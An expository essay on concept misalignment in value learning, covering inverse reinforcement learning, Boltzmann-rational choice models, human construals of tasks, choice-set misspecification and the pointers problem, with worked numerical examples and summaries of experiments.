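# Concept misalignment in value learning: how a wrong model of what people understand distorts the values a machine infers

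## How machines infer what people want from what they do

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do, choose or write down, so that a machine can act on it. Every value learning method needs an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that the person understands the task as the learner (the program doing the inferring) does, and acts almost optimally. Concept misalignment is a mismatch between the learner's representation of a task and the person's that the learner does not account for. The learner can then mistake a misunderstanding for a preference. For example, someone who walks past a good shop because she wrongly thinks it is shut behaves the same way as someone who dislikes the shop.

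*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises the problem within inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number that stands in for what someone values. IRL is a good place to start because its assumptions are explicit in its formulas.

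### A map with two destinations

Rane and colleagues use the example of Alice, who is crossing a city to get coffee at either a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Some of the buildings on the way are locked, and she could cut through the others. Suppose the city has only five places. Alice starts on a corner. On one side is an unlocked building with the bakery behind it, and on the other is a street with the fast-food restaurant at its end. She can only move forward, and each destination is two moves away.

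Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, here the five places, and A is the set of actions, such as entering the building or taking the street. The transition function T, also called the dynamics, gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the building is unlocked, entering it puts Alice inside with probability 1. If it were locked, the same action would leave her on the corner, so T would be a different function. R is the reward function, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook.

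A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that a person can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

An optimal policy makes this as large as possible in every state. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. If Alice's reward is 2 for reaching the bakery and 1 for reaching the fast-food restaurant, and γ is 0.9, then entering the building is worth 1.8 and taking the street is worth 0.9, because the reward comes with the second move and is discounted once. An optimal Alice therefore enters the building.

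### From a choice back to a reward

IRL runs this calculation backwards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as one of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". One difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave up looking for a single answer and computed a probability for each candidate by Bayes' rule:

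P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the learner's probability for a reward function before seeing anything. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted R would have behaved in this way. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed action:

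P(behaviour | R) = Πₜ π_R(aₜ | sₜ), where π_R(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

A person who follows π_R is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) collects the usual justifications for the formula, including that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that matches certain constraints drawn from the observed behaviour. Economists separately reached much the same formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which the person picks the best action, but her choices look random to an observer who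 sees only part of what she sees.

The formula applies to much more than walks through a city. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a learner can interpret a person comparing options, pushing a robot away or even switching it off as making a choice that the formula describes.

Suppose the learner watches Alice take the street once. It considers two reward functions, one that assigns 2 to the bakery and 1 to fast food, and one that assigns the reverse. Most people in town prefer the bakery, so the learner starts with a probability of 0.80 that Alice does too and 0.20 that she prefers fast food.

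| β | Probability of taking the street if she prefers the bakery | Probability of taking the street if she prefers fast food | Learner's new probability that she prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With β at 1, the learner infers that Alice probably prefers the bakery and made a mistake. With β at 5, it infers from the same walk and the same prior that she almost certainly doesn't prefer the bakery. The difference comes from β, which someone chose rather than observed.

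A wrong β does less harm than the table suggests. An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a closely related family of noisy policies, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. A learner that assumes half the true β will therefore infer rewards twice as large but in the same proportions. This doesn't show in the table because both candidates fix the size of the reward in advance. The choice of β still matters when data are scarce. In the gridworld tests (small maps made of squares) of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner did best on few demonstrations when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one, and in general a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. That fits the bottom row of the table, where a high β makes the learner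 nearly certain after one walk.

### What the likelihood takes for granted

The likelihood is a short formula with a good deal about Alice packed into it.

The formula assumes that Alice knows the true dynamics, because it has no separate symbol for what she believes about the door. The learner computes Q\* from T, and uses T both for what will happen when Alice tries the building and for what she expects to happen. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe the standard assumption as a policy that is optimal with respect to the true dynamics, plus decision noise.

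The formula assumes that Alice knows which options exist, because the sum in its denominator runs over every action open to her. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the alternatives objectively available to a person from the subset that the person "considers" or "perceives". If Alice never noticed the door, the street was the only option she knew of at the corner. She would have taken it whatever she thought of the coffee, so the learner should have stayed at 0.20.

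The formula assumes that she plans well, apart from random noise. The Q\* values are exact solutions to a planning problem, and noise enters only when she acts on them. This is harmless when she has only two moves to plan. But in chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he found that searching as good players do could cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100. A player who examines so few lines does not have the exact values that the formula assumes. The formula also does not describe someone who is still finding things out. To model such a person, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the true values with an estimate and assumes that the estimate approaches them over time.

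Finally, the method assumes that the person is pursuing R, which the learner is trying to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

β allows for mistakes, but only ones that are independent of one another. Suppose that Alice prefers the bakery, wrongly believes that the building is locked, and takes the street four mornings in a row. With β at 1, the formula gives each of these walks a probability of 0.29 if she prefers the bakery, and all four together a probability of 0.7%. If she prefers fast food, the four walks have a probability of 26%. The learner, which began with an 80% probability that she prefers the bakery, ends with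 a 90% probability that she prefers fast food. With β at 5, the four walks have a probability of about one in 70 million if she prefers the bakery. Random slips would sometimes have sent her the other way, but all four walks result from the same false belief, which the formula leaves out. Lowering β only slows the learner's move towards the wrong answer, and at β = 0 it learns nothing from her walks.

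Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, work through the mirror image of this case, in which the model already knows the reward. A person walks to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, yet the person takes route A four days running. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because under that model, given the current state, each action is independent of all the earlier ones:

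p(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

When a person repeats an error, the ordinary Boltzmann model doesn't learn to predict it if the reward is fixed, and if the reward can change, the model fits the error by changing the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan propose applying the exponential formula to whole policies instead of separate paths, so that taking route A on Monday raises the probability of route A on Tuesday. They found that in some environments the ordinary Boltzmann model predicts people no better than a random baseline. Their alternative did much better with real players of a cooperative cooking game, though it also assumes that people are near-optimal most of the time.

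### Why researchers assumed optimality anyway

The people who built these methods already knew all this, and they had decent reasons for their choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say that an engineer wants a theory of human decisions to apply in any new setting and to be accurate. A theory of rational choice meets the first requirement very well. Once the learner knows what a person values, it can work out what the person will do in a new setting, using the same mathematics that engineers already use to control machines.

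A learner that only copies behaviour cannot adapt when circumstances change. If the bakery moves across town, having memorised "take the street" no longer helps, but a learner that knows what Alice likes can compute a new route. Rawat and Rust give an example from economic policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. Economists instead inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the market would behave under other rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A false assumption can therefore still be useful for predicting and recommending routes. Finding out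 what someone values is a harder test of the assumption, because the inferred reward is itself the answer.

The assumption is false as a description of people. Simon argued in 1955 that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the computations of classical rationality in choices of any complexity. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman then showed that people's errors are systematic. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to belong to an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same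 answers. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant, both groups put the probability at one half. The experiment tested probability judgments rather than choices of route through a city, but the result is still a problem for β, which treats errors as random, because both groups ignored the same information.

Ho and Griffiths argue that it is hard to build known biases into the formula because psychology's list of biases is tied to particular situations, and in a new one it is hard to know which will dominate. Large amounts of data can partly replace theory. A neural network trained on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted such choices better than any existing psychological theory, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than anyone had collected before, and it learned only about gambles. Banerjee and colleagues think the situation has changed in recent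 years, as cognitive scientists have developed general theories of how people with limited attention simplify a task before they plan, forming what is called a construal. Practice has changed more slowly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on learning from people's preferences between a model's outputs, still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human choice, usually with one fixed β for the overall noise.

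A standard learner can adjust only R. It takes the dynamics, the list of options and the quality of Alice's planning as given, so it must explain her behaviour by changing its estimate of what she wants or treat it as noise. A wrong β does limited damage because it mostly changes the scale of the inferred reward, but a false belief about a door changed which coffee the learner thought she liked. So for each of these assumptions, we need to ask what the learner gets wrong when the assumption fails.

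## Concept misalignment and the values it makes a learner infer

In Rane and colleagues' version of the story, Alice wants coffee and would choose the bakery over the fast-food restaurant however far away it was, if she knew she could reach both. The restaurant is on the street, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can enter only through a building on her way. Alice doesn't notice that the building is unlocked, so she thinks the restaurant is the only place she can get coffee and goes there. A standard learner infers that she prefers fast food.

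### How people simplify a task before they plan

A person who overlooks a door may be planning with a simplified version of the task rather than being careless. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call this simplified version a construal and compare it to a map, which is useful because it leaves out most of what a satellite photograph would include.

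In their model, a task contains a number of separate cause-and-effect relationships. For example, walking into the couch stops you, and pulling on the coffee table moves it. A construal c is a subset of these relationships φ₁, …, φ_N, and multiplying the chosen ones together gives the dynamics that the person plans with:

T̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), taken over the relationships φᵢ in c

The states, the actions and the reward are the same as in the real task. Someone who leaves the couch out of her construal can work out a sensible plan for pulling the table, and then back into the couch when she carries it out. Ho and colleagues therefore score a construal by how well the resulting plan π_c does in the real task, and subtract a cost for everything the person has to keep in mind:

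value of representation = U(π_c) − |c|

Here U(π_c) is the reward the plan earns under the true dynamics, and |c| is the number of relationships in the construal. They call a construal chosen by this standard value-guided.

In the small city with five places, going to the bakery is worth 1.8 to Alice and going for fast food is worth 0.9. Suppose she treats every building as an obstacle by default, and the effort of keeping one unlocked door in mind reduces a construal's value by 1. A construal with the door is then worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and one without it is worth 0.9, so she does better to ignore the door and have fast food. If she liked the bakery twice as much, the door would be worth noticing. A standard learner can therefore misread the behavior of even an ideal simplifier. Her loss is limited, though, because someone who picks the best construal never gives up more reward than she saves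 in mental effort.

To test whether people simplify in this way, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The whole maze was visible, so nobody lacked the information. The model subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle in a construal, so an obstacle is worth including only if knowing about it saves more than about one step. Across the 84 obstacles, people tended to report greater awareness of those the model predicted they would include (χ²(1) = 23.03, with an effect size of 0.52, which statisticians usually consider large).

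People might also notice an obstacle just because their route takes them past it. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. In a third, with 156 people, some obstacles mattered a great deal for the plan but stood far from the best route. In the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho gives the example of a truck that blocks a distant bridge. A driver who knows about the truck takes another road and never comes near it. Half of the people in the third experiment then saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how accurate and confident they were.

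Ho and colleagues also ran two control groups that did no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear, and another of 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. What the planners remembered was not fully explained by what these people remembered, or by ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal or how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. On all nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined statistical model worsened its fit the most or second most of any predictor.

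This is good evidence that people leave things out of their plans, and that what they leave out depends on what they are trying to do. It is weaker evidence that they choose the best possible construal. Ho and colleagues found the best one by trying all 128 subsets of the obstacles in each maze, and they left open how a person could find it without doing the same. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the earlier data and adds an eye-tracking experiment. People tended to notice irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones, which the original model does not predict. A version that blends each obstacle's importance with that of its neighbours, like a spotlight that cannot pick out a single object, fitted people's reports better in all three datasets. People also differed a lot in how strongly neighbouring obstacles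 affected them. So to predict whether Alice overlooks the door, a learner would need to know something about her and about what stands near the door, as well as what the door is worth to her.

People also reuse old simplifications. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) proposes that people also avoid the effort of switching from one representation to another, and tests this in two preregistered studies with 377 and 294 adults. The mazes were made of blocks with notches in them. At first the notches were useless, and people sensibly ignored them. In later mazes the notches were shortcuts, but people kept ignoring them. In the larger study, with twelve training mazes and eight test mazes, the reported effect of training was −1.90 with a standard error of 0.17, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

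In an essay for the psychologists' society SPSP, Ho explains the idea with a building that stands in someone's way. The person can think of it as one large obstacle, or as a set of rooms and hallways they might be able to walk through. People can rarely walk through a building to get where they are going, so treating buildings as obstacles is nearly always right, and the habit persists when it is wrong. Ho links this to an experiment from the 1940s, in which the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks and told them to mount the lit candle on the wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf. People kept missing it, although everyone accepts the answer on hearing it. Similarly, Alice may have known that some buildings are open to the public, and would have said so if asked, but not used that knowledge when she planned.

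### Inferring the construal together with the reward

Rane and colleagues turn this theory around and give the learner two unknowns, the reward R and the dynamics T̃ that the person planned with. They call this the inverse construal problem. Given an observed path ζ, which is a sequence of states and actions, the learner computes a probability for each combination of reward and construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

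P(ζ | R, T̃) = Πₜ π_(R,T̃)(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy π_(R,T̃) is near-optimal, as in ordinary IRL, but the learner computes it as though T̃ were the true dynamics, because the person plans in T̃ even though she acts in T. To infer her values alone, the learner takes each reward function and sums its joint probabilities with all possible construals. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which every construal except the true dynamics has a probability of zero, which amounts to being certain in advance that the person understands the task correctly.

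At the corner where Alice took the street, the learner with β at 5 was certain that she knew about the door, and a single walk raised its probability that she prefers fast food from 0.20 to 0.96. If it instead allows an even chance that she hasn't noticed the door, the probability rises to only 0.33 after one walk and is still 0.33 after four identical walks, because someone who hasn't noticed the door takes the street every time, whatever she prefers. To learn more, the learner has to see Alice somewhere else, where disliking the bakery and not knowing about the door would lead to different behaviour.

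Rane and colleagues built three such places as mazes, each with a starting point, a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks. Dark squares stop movement, and light squares, called notches, let the walker through. The pink goal, which stands for the bakery, is nearer, but a walker can reach it without using a notch in only one of the mazes. The simulated walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood notches, which makes four scenarios with three walks each. From these walks, a reward-only learner inferred just the preference, while a joint learner inferred both the preference and the construal.

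The two learners did about equally well with walkers who understood notches, but they differed on the walker who preferred pink and did not understand notches. She went to yellow in the two mazes where she saw no way to pink, and to pink in the third. The reward-only learner inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, whereas the joint learner inferred that she preferred pink, although she had gone there only once.

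Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people replays of the walks and asked them two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether she realised she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Does the walker understand notches? | Goal she prefers | People who inferred the preference correctly | Reward-only learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% | Right |
| Yes | Yellow | 98% | Right |
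| No | Yellow | 98% | Right |
| No | Pink | 70% | Wrong |

The 70% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. People's inferences about preferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the reward-only learner's. These correlations are less informative than they seem, because each covers only four scenarios and the learners disagree about the walker's preference in only one of them. The evidence that the joint model describes human judgment comes mostly from that one scenario, where 70% of people agreed with it.

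The participants also had help from the instructions. According to the walkthrough in Rane and colleagues' appendix, they told participants that each walker always picks her preferred goal if she thinks it is accessible, and that the notches can be hard to see. So participants did not have to think of the possibility that a walker had missed something. The experiment shows that people can use this idea to infer a preference once they have it, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

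Rane and colleagues also made the joint learner's task easier by including the correct construal in its list of candidates. The learner only had to decide whether a walker understood notches or treated whole blocks as obstacles. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a simple hard-coded model "would clearly be insufficient" there. The number of candidates doubles with each detail a person might leave out, so twenty details give about a million construals, and the learner has to plan in each one. If the true construal isn't on the list, the learner again has to explain the person's misunderstanding with whatever its model does include, such as the reward.

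### A worked illustration with three mazes

The following calculation uses invented numbers and a much simpler model than Rane and colleagues' simulations, but it has the same structure as their difficult scenario. Alice goes to yellow in the first two mazes and to pink in the third, the only maze where pink can be reached without notches. When Alice believes she can reach both goals, she picks the one she likes less 5% of the time, and when she sees a way to only one goal, she goes there.

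| Goal Alice prefers | Does she see the notches? | Probability of yellow, yellow, pink | Joint learner's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Pink | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 90.7% |
| Yellow | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 4.8% |

The reward-only learner considers only the two rows in which Alice sees the notches. If it starts with even odds between them, it ends with a 5% probability that she prefers pink. The joint learner starts with equal odds on all four rows and ends with a probability of about 91% that she prefers pink.

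Most of the difference comes from the third walk. After the first two, the reward-only learner assigns a 0.3% probability to Alice preferring pink, and the joint learner assigns 35%. The reward-only learner then treats the trip to pink as a slip, because one slip by someone who prefers yellow is more likely than two slips by someone who prefers pink. The joint learner considers it possible that Alice thought she had a choice only in the third maze.

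This result does not require equal priors. If the learner's prior probability that Alice overlooks the notches is only 10%, it still ends with 68% for pink, and it favours yellow only if that prior is below about 4.5%. The joint learner can also go wrong. With these numbers, someone who sees every notch and prefers yellow will slip in the third maze and leave the same record about 4.5% of the time. The joint learner will then wrongly infer that she prefers pink and missed the notches.

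### Is concept alignment a prerequisite?

Rane and colleagues argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use, so concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment, which "may often be impossible to achieve" without it. In a companion paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that AI systems and people must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values.

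The argument assumes that people act on their construal of a task rather than on the task itself. The maze experiments support this assumption well, at least for planning routes on a screen.

The argument also needs the premise that values depend on concepts, which the formal work does not establish. The equations treat R and T̃ as separate quantities, and Alice likes the bakery just as much whether or not she has noticed the door. Her construal affects what she does, and therefore what the learner can conclude about her values. *Concept Alignment* gives an example closer to the premise. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more, so a child and an adult might find it hard to agree on a fair way to share juice. A child without the concept of volume plausibly cannot want everyone to have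 the same volume. But an adult who learns that the child judges amounts by height can still work out what the child wants, without sharing the child's concept. Similarly, the joint learner keeps the true dynamics and models Alice's version alongside them. Value learning therefore does not require alignment in the sense of having the same concepts, but the learner does need to account for the difference.

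Perhaps a learner could not model some people's concepts at all, but the same difficulty arises between people, and they still manage to learn what others want. *Concept Alignment* gives two examples of the difficulty. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist mean such different things by "motion" that neither can assess the other's claims by his own standards. In the other example, taken from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and endlessly many other meanings. The paper grants that two people can have somewhat different ideas of an apple and still understand each other well enough.

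The claim that concepts must come first is also hard to reconcile with the joint learner, which estimates the construal and the reward together from the same three walks. It would struggle to estimate the construal first because, if Ho and colleagues are right, what people notice depends partly on what they want. A learner that knows nothing about Alice's tastes therefore has less evidence about what she overlooked. Putting concepts first makes more sense when the poor concepts are the machine's own. *Concept Alignment* mentions a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, as the paper describes it, the car had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. A system that fails to recognise a pedestrian can make little use of even a perfect account of how much people value pedestrians' lives.

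The last premise is that a learner that ignores construals gets people's values wrong. This happened in one of the four scenarios. In two others, the walker understood notches, so her construal matched the learner's. In the remaining scenario, the walker did not understand notches, but the reward-only learner still correctly inferred that she preferred yellow, because she would have gone to yellow anyway. Concept alignment is therefore not strictly necessary for inferring the right values. But a learner that ignores construals cannot be relied on, because it cannot distinguish this walker from the one whose preference it gets wrong.

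How much this matters depends on how often a difference in construal changes what people do. We can't estimate that from four scenarios designed to show the problem, or from the theoretical bound that Rane and colleagues quote, which limits the size of the loss rather than its frequency. In the illustration with three mazes, the reward-only learner was in effect counting visits, and each extra visit to a goal multiplied the odds in favour of that goal by 19. It inferred the wrong preference for Alice because she saw no way to pink in two of the three mazes. If pink had been openly reachable in two of them, the learner would have assigned a 95% probability to her preferring pink, even with no information about notches.

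Most differences may be harmless, because a good construal leaves out things that would hardly change the plan. In da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' experiment, people solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and kept close to the best path, although they varied widely in which obstacles they noticed. A learner that saw only their moves would have had little to misread. But these mazes had a single goal, so unlike Alice, people who overlooked something had no second-best goal to settle for. High stakes may also help, since in Banerjee and colleagues' driving simulations, a bias towards ignoring parked cars affected behaviour less than a bias towards ignoring traffic cones, which are much less serious to hit. In the notches experiments, however, people kept a simplification after it had stopped being a good one, and the same is likely wherever a task changes and nothing draws attention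 to the change.

The learner's error also depends on how believable the wrong explanation is. Rane and colleagues give several everyday examples: a driver who merges towards a car in her blind spot does not want to ram it, someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not know she is eligible, and a shopper who buys the expensive version of a product may not have seen the cheaper one. Almost nobody wants to ram another car, so a learner with a reasonable prior over rewards will treat the merge as a mistake even if it has no model of blind spots. But plenty of people really are uninterested in a benefit or like expensive things, so the prior does not rule out the wrong explanation in those cases. Someone can also go without a benefit for years because nothing alerts her to it, and each year adds to the evidence that she does not want it.

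## Misunderstanding a task and wanting something else

An unnoticed door is only one possible reason for Alice's trip to the fast-food restaurant. The table below lists six. Each places the difference between Alice and the learner in a different part of the formal model, and they lead to different predictions about what she would do if told the truth. In the fifth, the bakery's coffee is better because it is fairly traded, and Alice has never come across the idea of fair trade.

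| Why Alice buys fast food | Where she differs from the learner's model | What she does when told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the bakery is closed today | Her belief about which state in S the world is in | Goes to the bakery |
| She thinks the door is locked | Her dynamics, T̃ instead of T | Goes to the bakery |
| She has never heard of the bakery | The set of options she chooses from | Goes to the bakery, once she knows what it sells |
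| She means to go to the bakery but gives in when she smells the fries | Her planner, which turns R into actions | Says she knew that already, and buys fast food |
| She has no concept of fair trade | Her set of states, in which the two coffees are the same | Nothing new until she learns the concept, and then perhaps either |
| She prefers fast food | R | Buys fast food |

The test in the last column replaces Alice's false beliefs with true ones, changes nothing else about her, and checks whether her choice changes. If it does, the misunderstanding explains her original choice. If it doesn't, she may still have misunderstood something that didn't affect her choice, like the walker in the maze experiment who overlooked the notches but wanted the yellow goal anyway.

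The first three rows all describe mistakes about facts, and the boundaries between them depend partly on how the modeller set up the task. For example, a locked door is part of the dynamics if the map never changes, and part of the state if someone locks and unlocks it. Rane and colleagues mention a surgeon who doesn't realise that a tool is still inside the patient, which is a false belief about the state, and a teenager who doesn't realise how harmful vaping is, which is a false belief about an action's consequences. The distinction still matters for prediction, because someone who thinks the bakery is closed today may look again tomorrow, but someone who has never heard of it won't.

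The test works less well for planning failures. If Alice gives in to temptation, telling her the truth changes nothing, so she looks the same as someone who prefers fast food. A learner would have to vary something else, for example by letting her order the night before. Other planning failures are easier to expose. A chess player who misses a winning move already knows the rules, so repeating them won't help, but she will change her mind when someone shows her the winning line. The "truth" in the test therefore has to include both the facts and their consequences.

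### Being wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) covers the case in the third row. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

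The choice set C contains the options a person is choosing among, and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum over C. The person chooses from C_H, but the robot interprets her choice as though she had chosen from C_R. When these sets differ, the robot divides by the wrong sum. If she picks something outside C_R, which the robot's model treats as impossible, the robot can tell that the model is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. The danger arises when her choice is in both sets, because the robot then sees no sign of the error.

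Freedman and colleagues simulated these cases on four maps of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and how much she minded each extra step. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her choice set. The robot then inferred her reward twice, once with her actual choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first, so a negative number means the wrong choice set helped. They ran 24 trials of each kind.

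| The robot's mistake about the person's options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| It left out some that she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| It added some that she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| It did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It added some that she lacked | No, only the robot's list had it | 0.228 |
| It did both | No, only the robot's list had it | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the robot's mistake usually wasn't large enough to change what it did. The average was also close to zero when the person had the best option, and Freedman and colleagues give a proof that explains why. Suppose she would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot loses some amount by assuming the second set when the first is correct, it gains exactly that amount in the reverse case. So if both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is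 zero.

The average regret in the last row is much higher, although one trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava, so she seemed to have picked the longest path with the most lava on purpose, and the robot inferred that she liked both long paths and lava.

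They suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, since this makes the harmless mistakes more likely and the worst one rarer. This is sensible protection against leaving out options the person had, but it doesn't help the shopper or Alice, who each had only one option in mind, because the learner's list was already too long. If a person considers at least two options and the robot's list includes them all, the robot can see that she rejected something worse. The shopper rejected nothing, so the robot sees her take the worse of two packets and learns the reverse of the truth. The learner needs to be uncertain about what the person noticed, which is how the joint learner avoided being misled by Alice's repeated walks.

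Freedman and colleagues drew most of their choice sets at random and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They also tried one set based on a plausible human error. The simulated person assumed that a demonstration had to end at the goal, because "goal" can mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal. In this case the missing option came from a difference in concepts, so the problems listed in the first table can cause one another.

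### Values about things that may not exist

It is easy to tell Alice the truth about the door because the door exists. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about cases where nothing in the world may correspond to what someone cares about.

Wentworth starts from the premise that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe, which statisticians call latent variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smiling face, and she can also care about the happiness of people she will never meet. So a machine should serve what she values, not her estimates of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out, so the AI may infer that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

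But some of the things people infer don't exist. Suppose a woman leaves a cup of coffee on her grandmother's grave every week because she wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she may stop, or carry on because it helps her remember her grandmother. Neither reaction shows what would count as satisfying her original wish. Her false belief is part of the description of what she wants, whereas Alice's false belief in the first table kept her from getting something she wanted.

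Wentworth's pointers problem is the general question of which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. A machine that adopts the person's model will predict the world badly, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats this as a problem of translation. An agent replaces an old model of the world, O₀, with a new one, O₁, but its utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward function, gives values only to states of O₀. De Blanc proposes finding a function φ that maps each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, and then using U ∘ φ, which translates a state before evaluating it. The structure of the two models should determine φ,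 so that the names of the states make no difference.

The woman's decisions then depend on φ. If φ translates every real state into the same odds of a happy ghost, the ghost adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect her decisions. If φ instead depends on what her actions used to lead to, it may translate "coffee on the grave" as "happy ghost", and she should keep bringing coffee. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* notes its similarity to de Blanc's work and argues that the puzzle comes from treating the person's model as fixed. People learn, so the reviewer would define their values on a loose basic model that many detailed theories of the world could fill in, and give each theory its own translation back to the basic model. This works well for someone whose idea of a tree survives learning about cells, but it is less clear that it works for ghosts.

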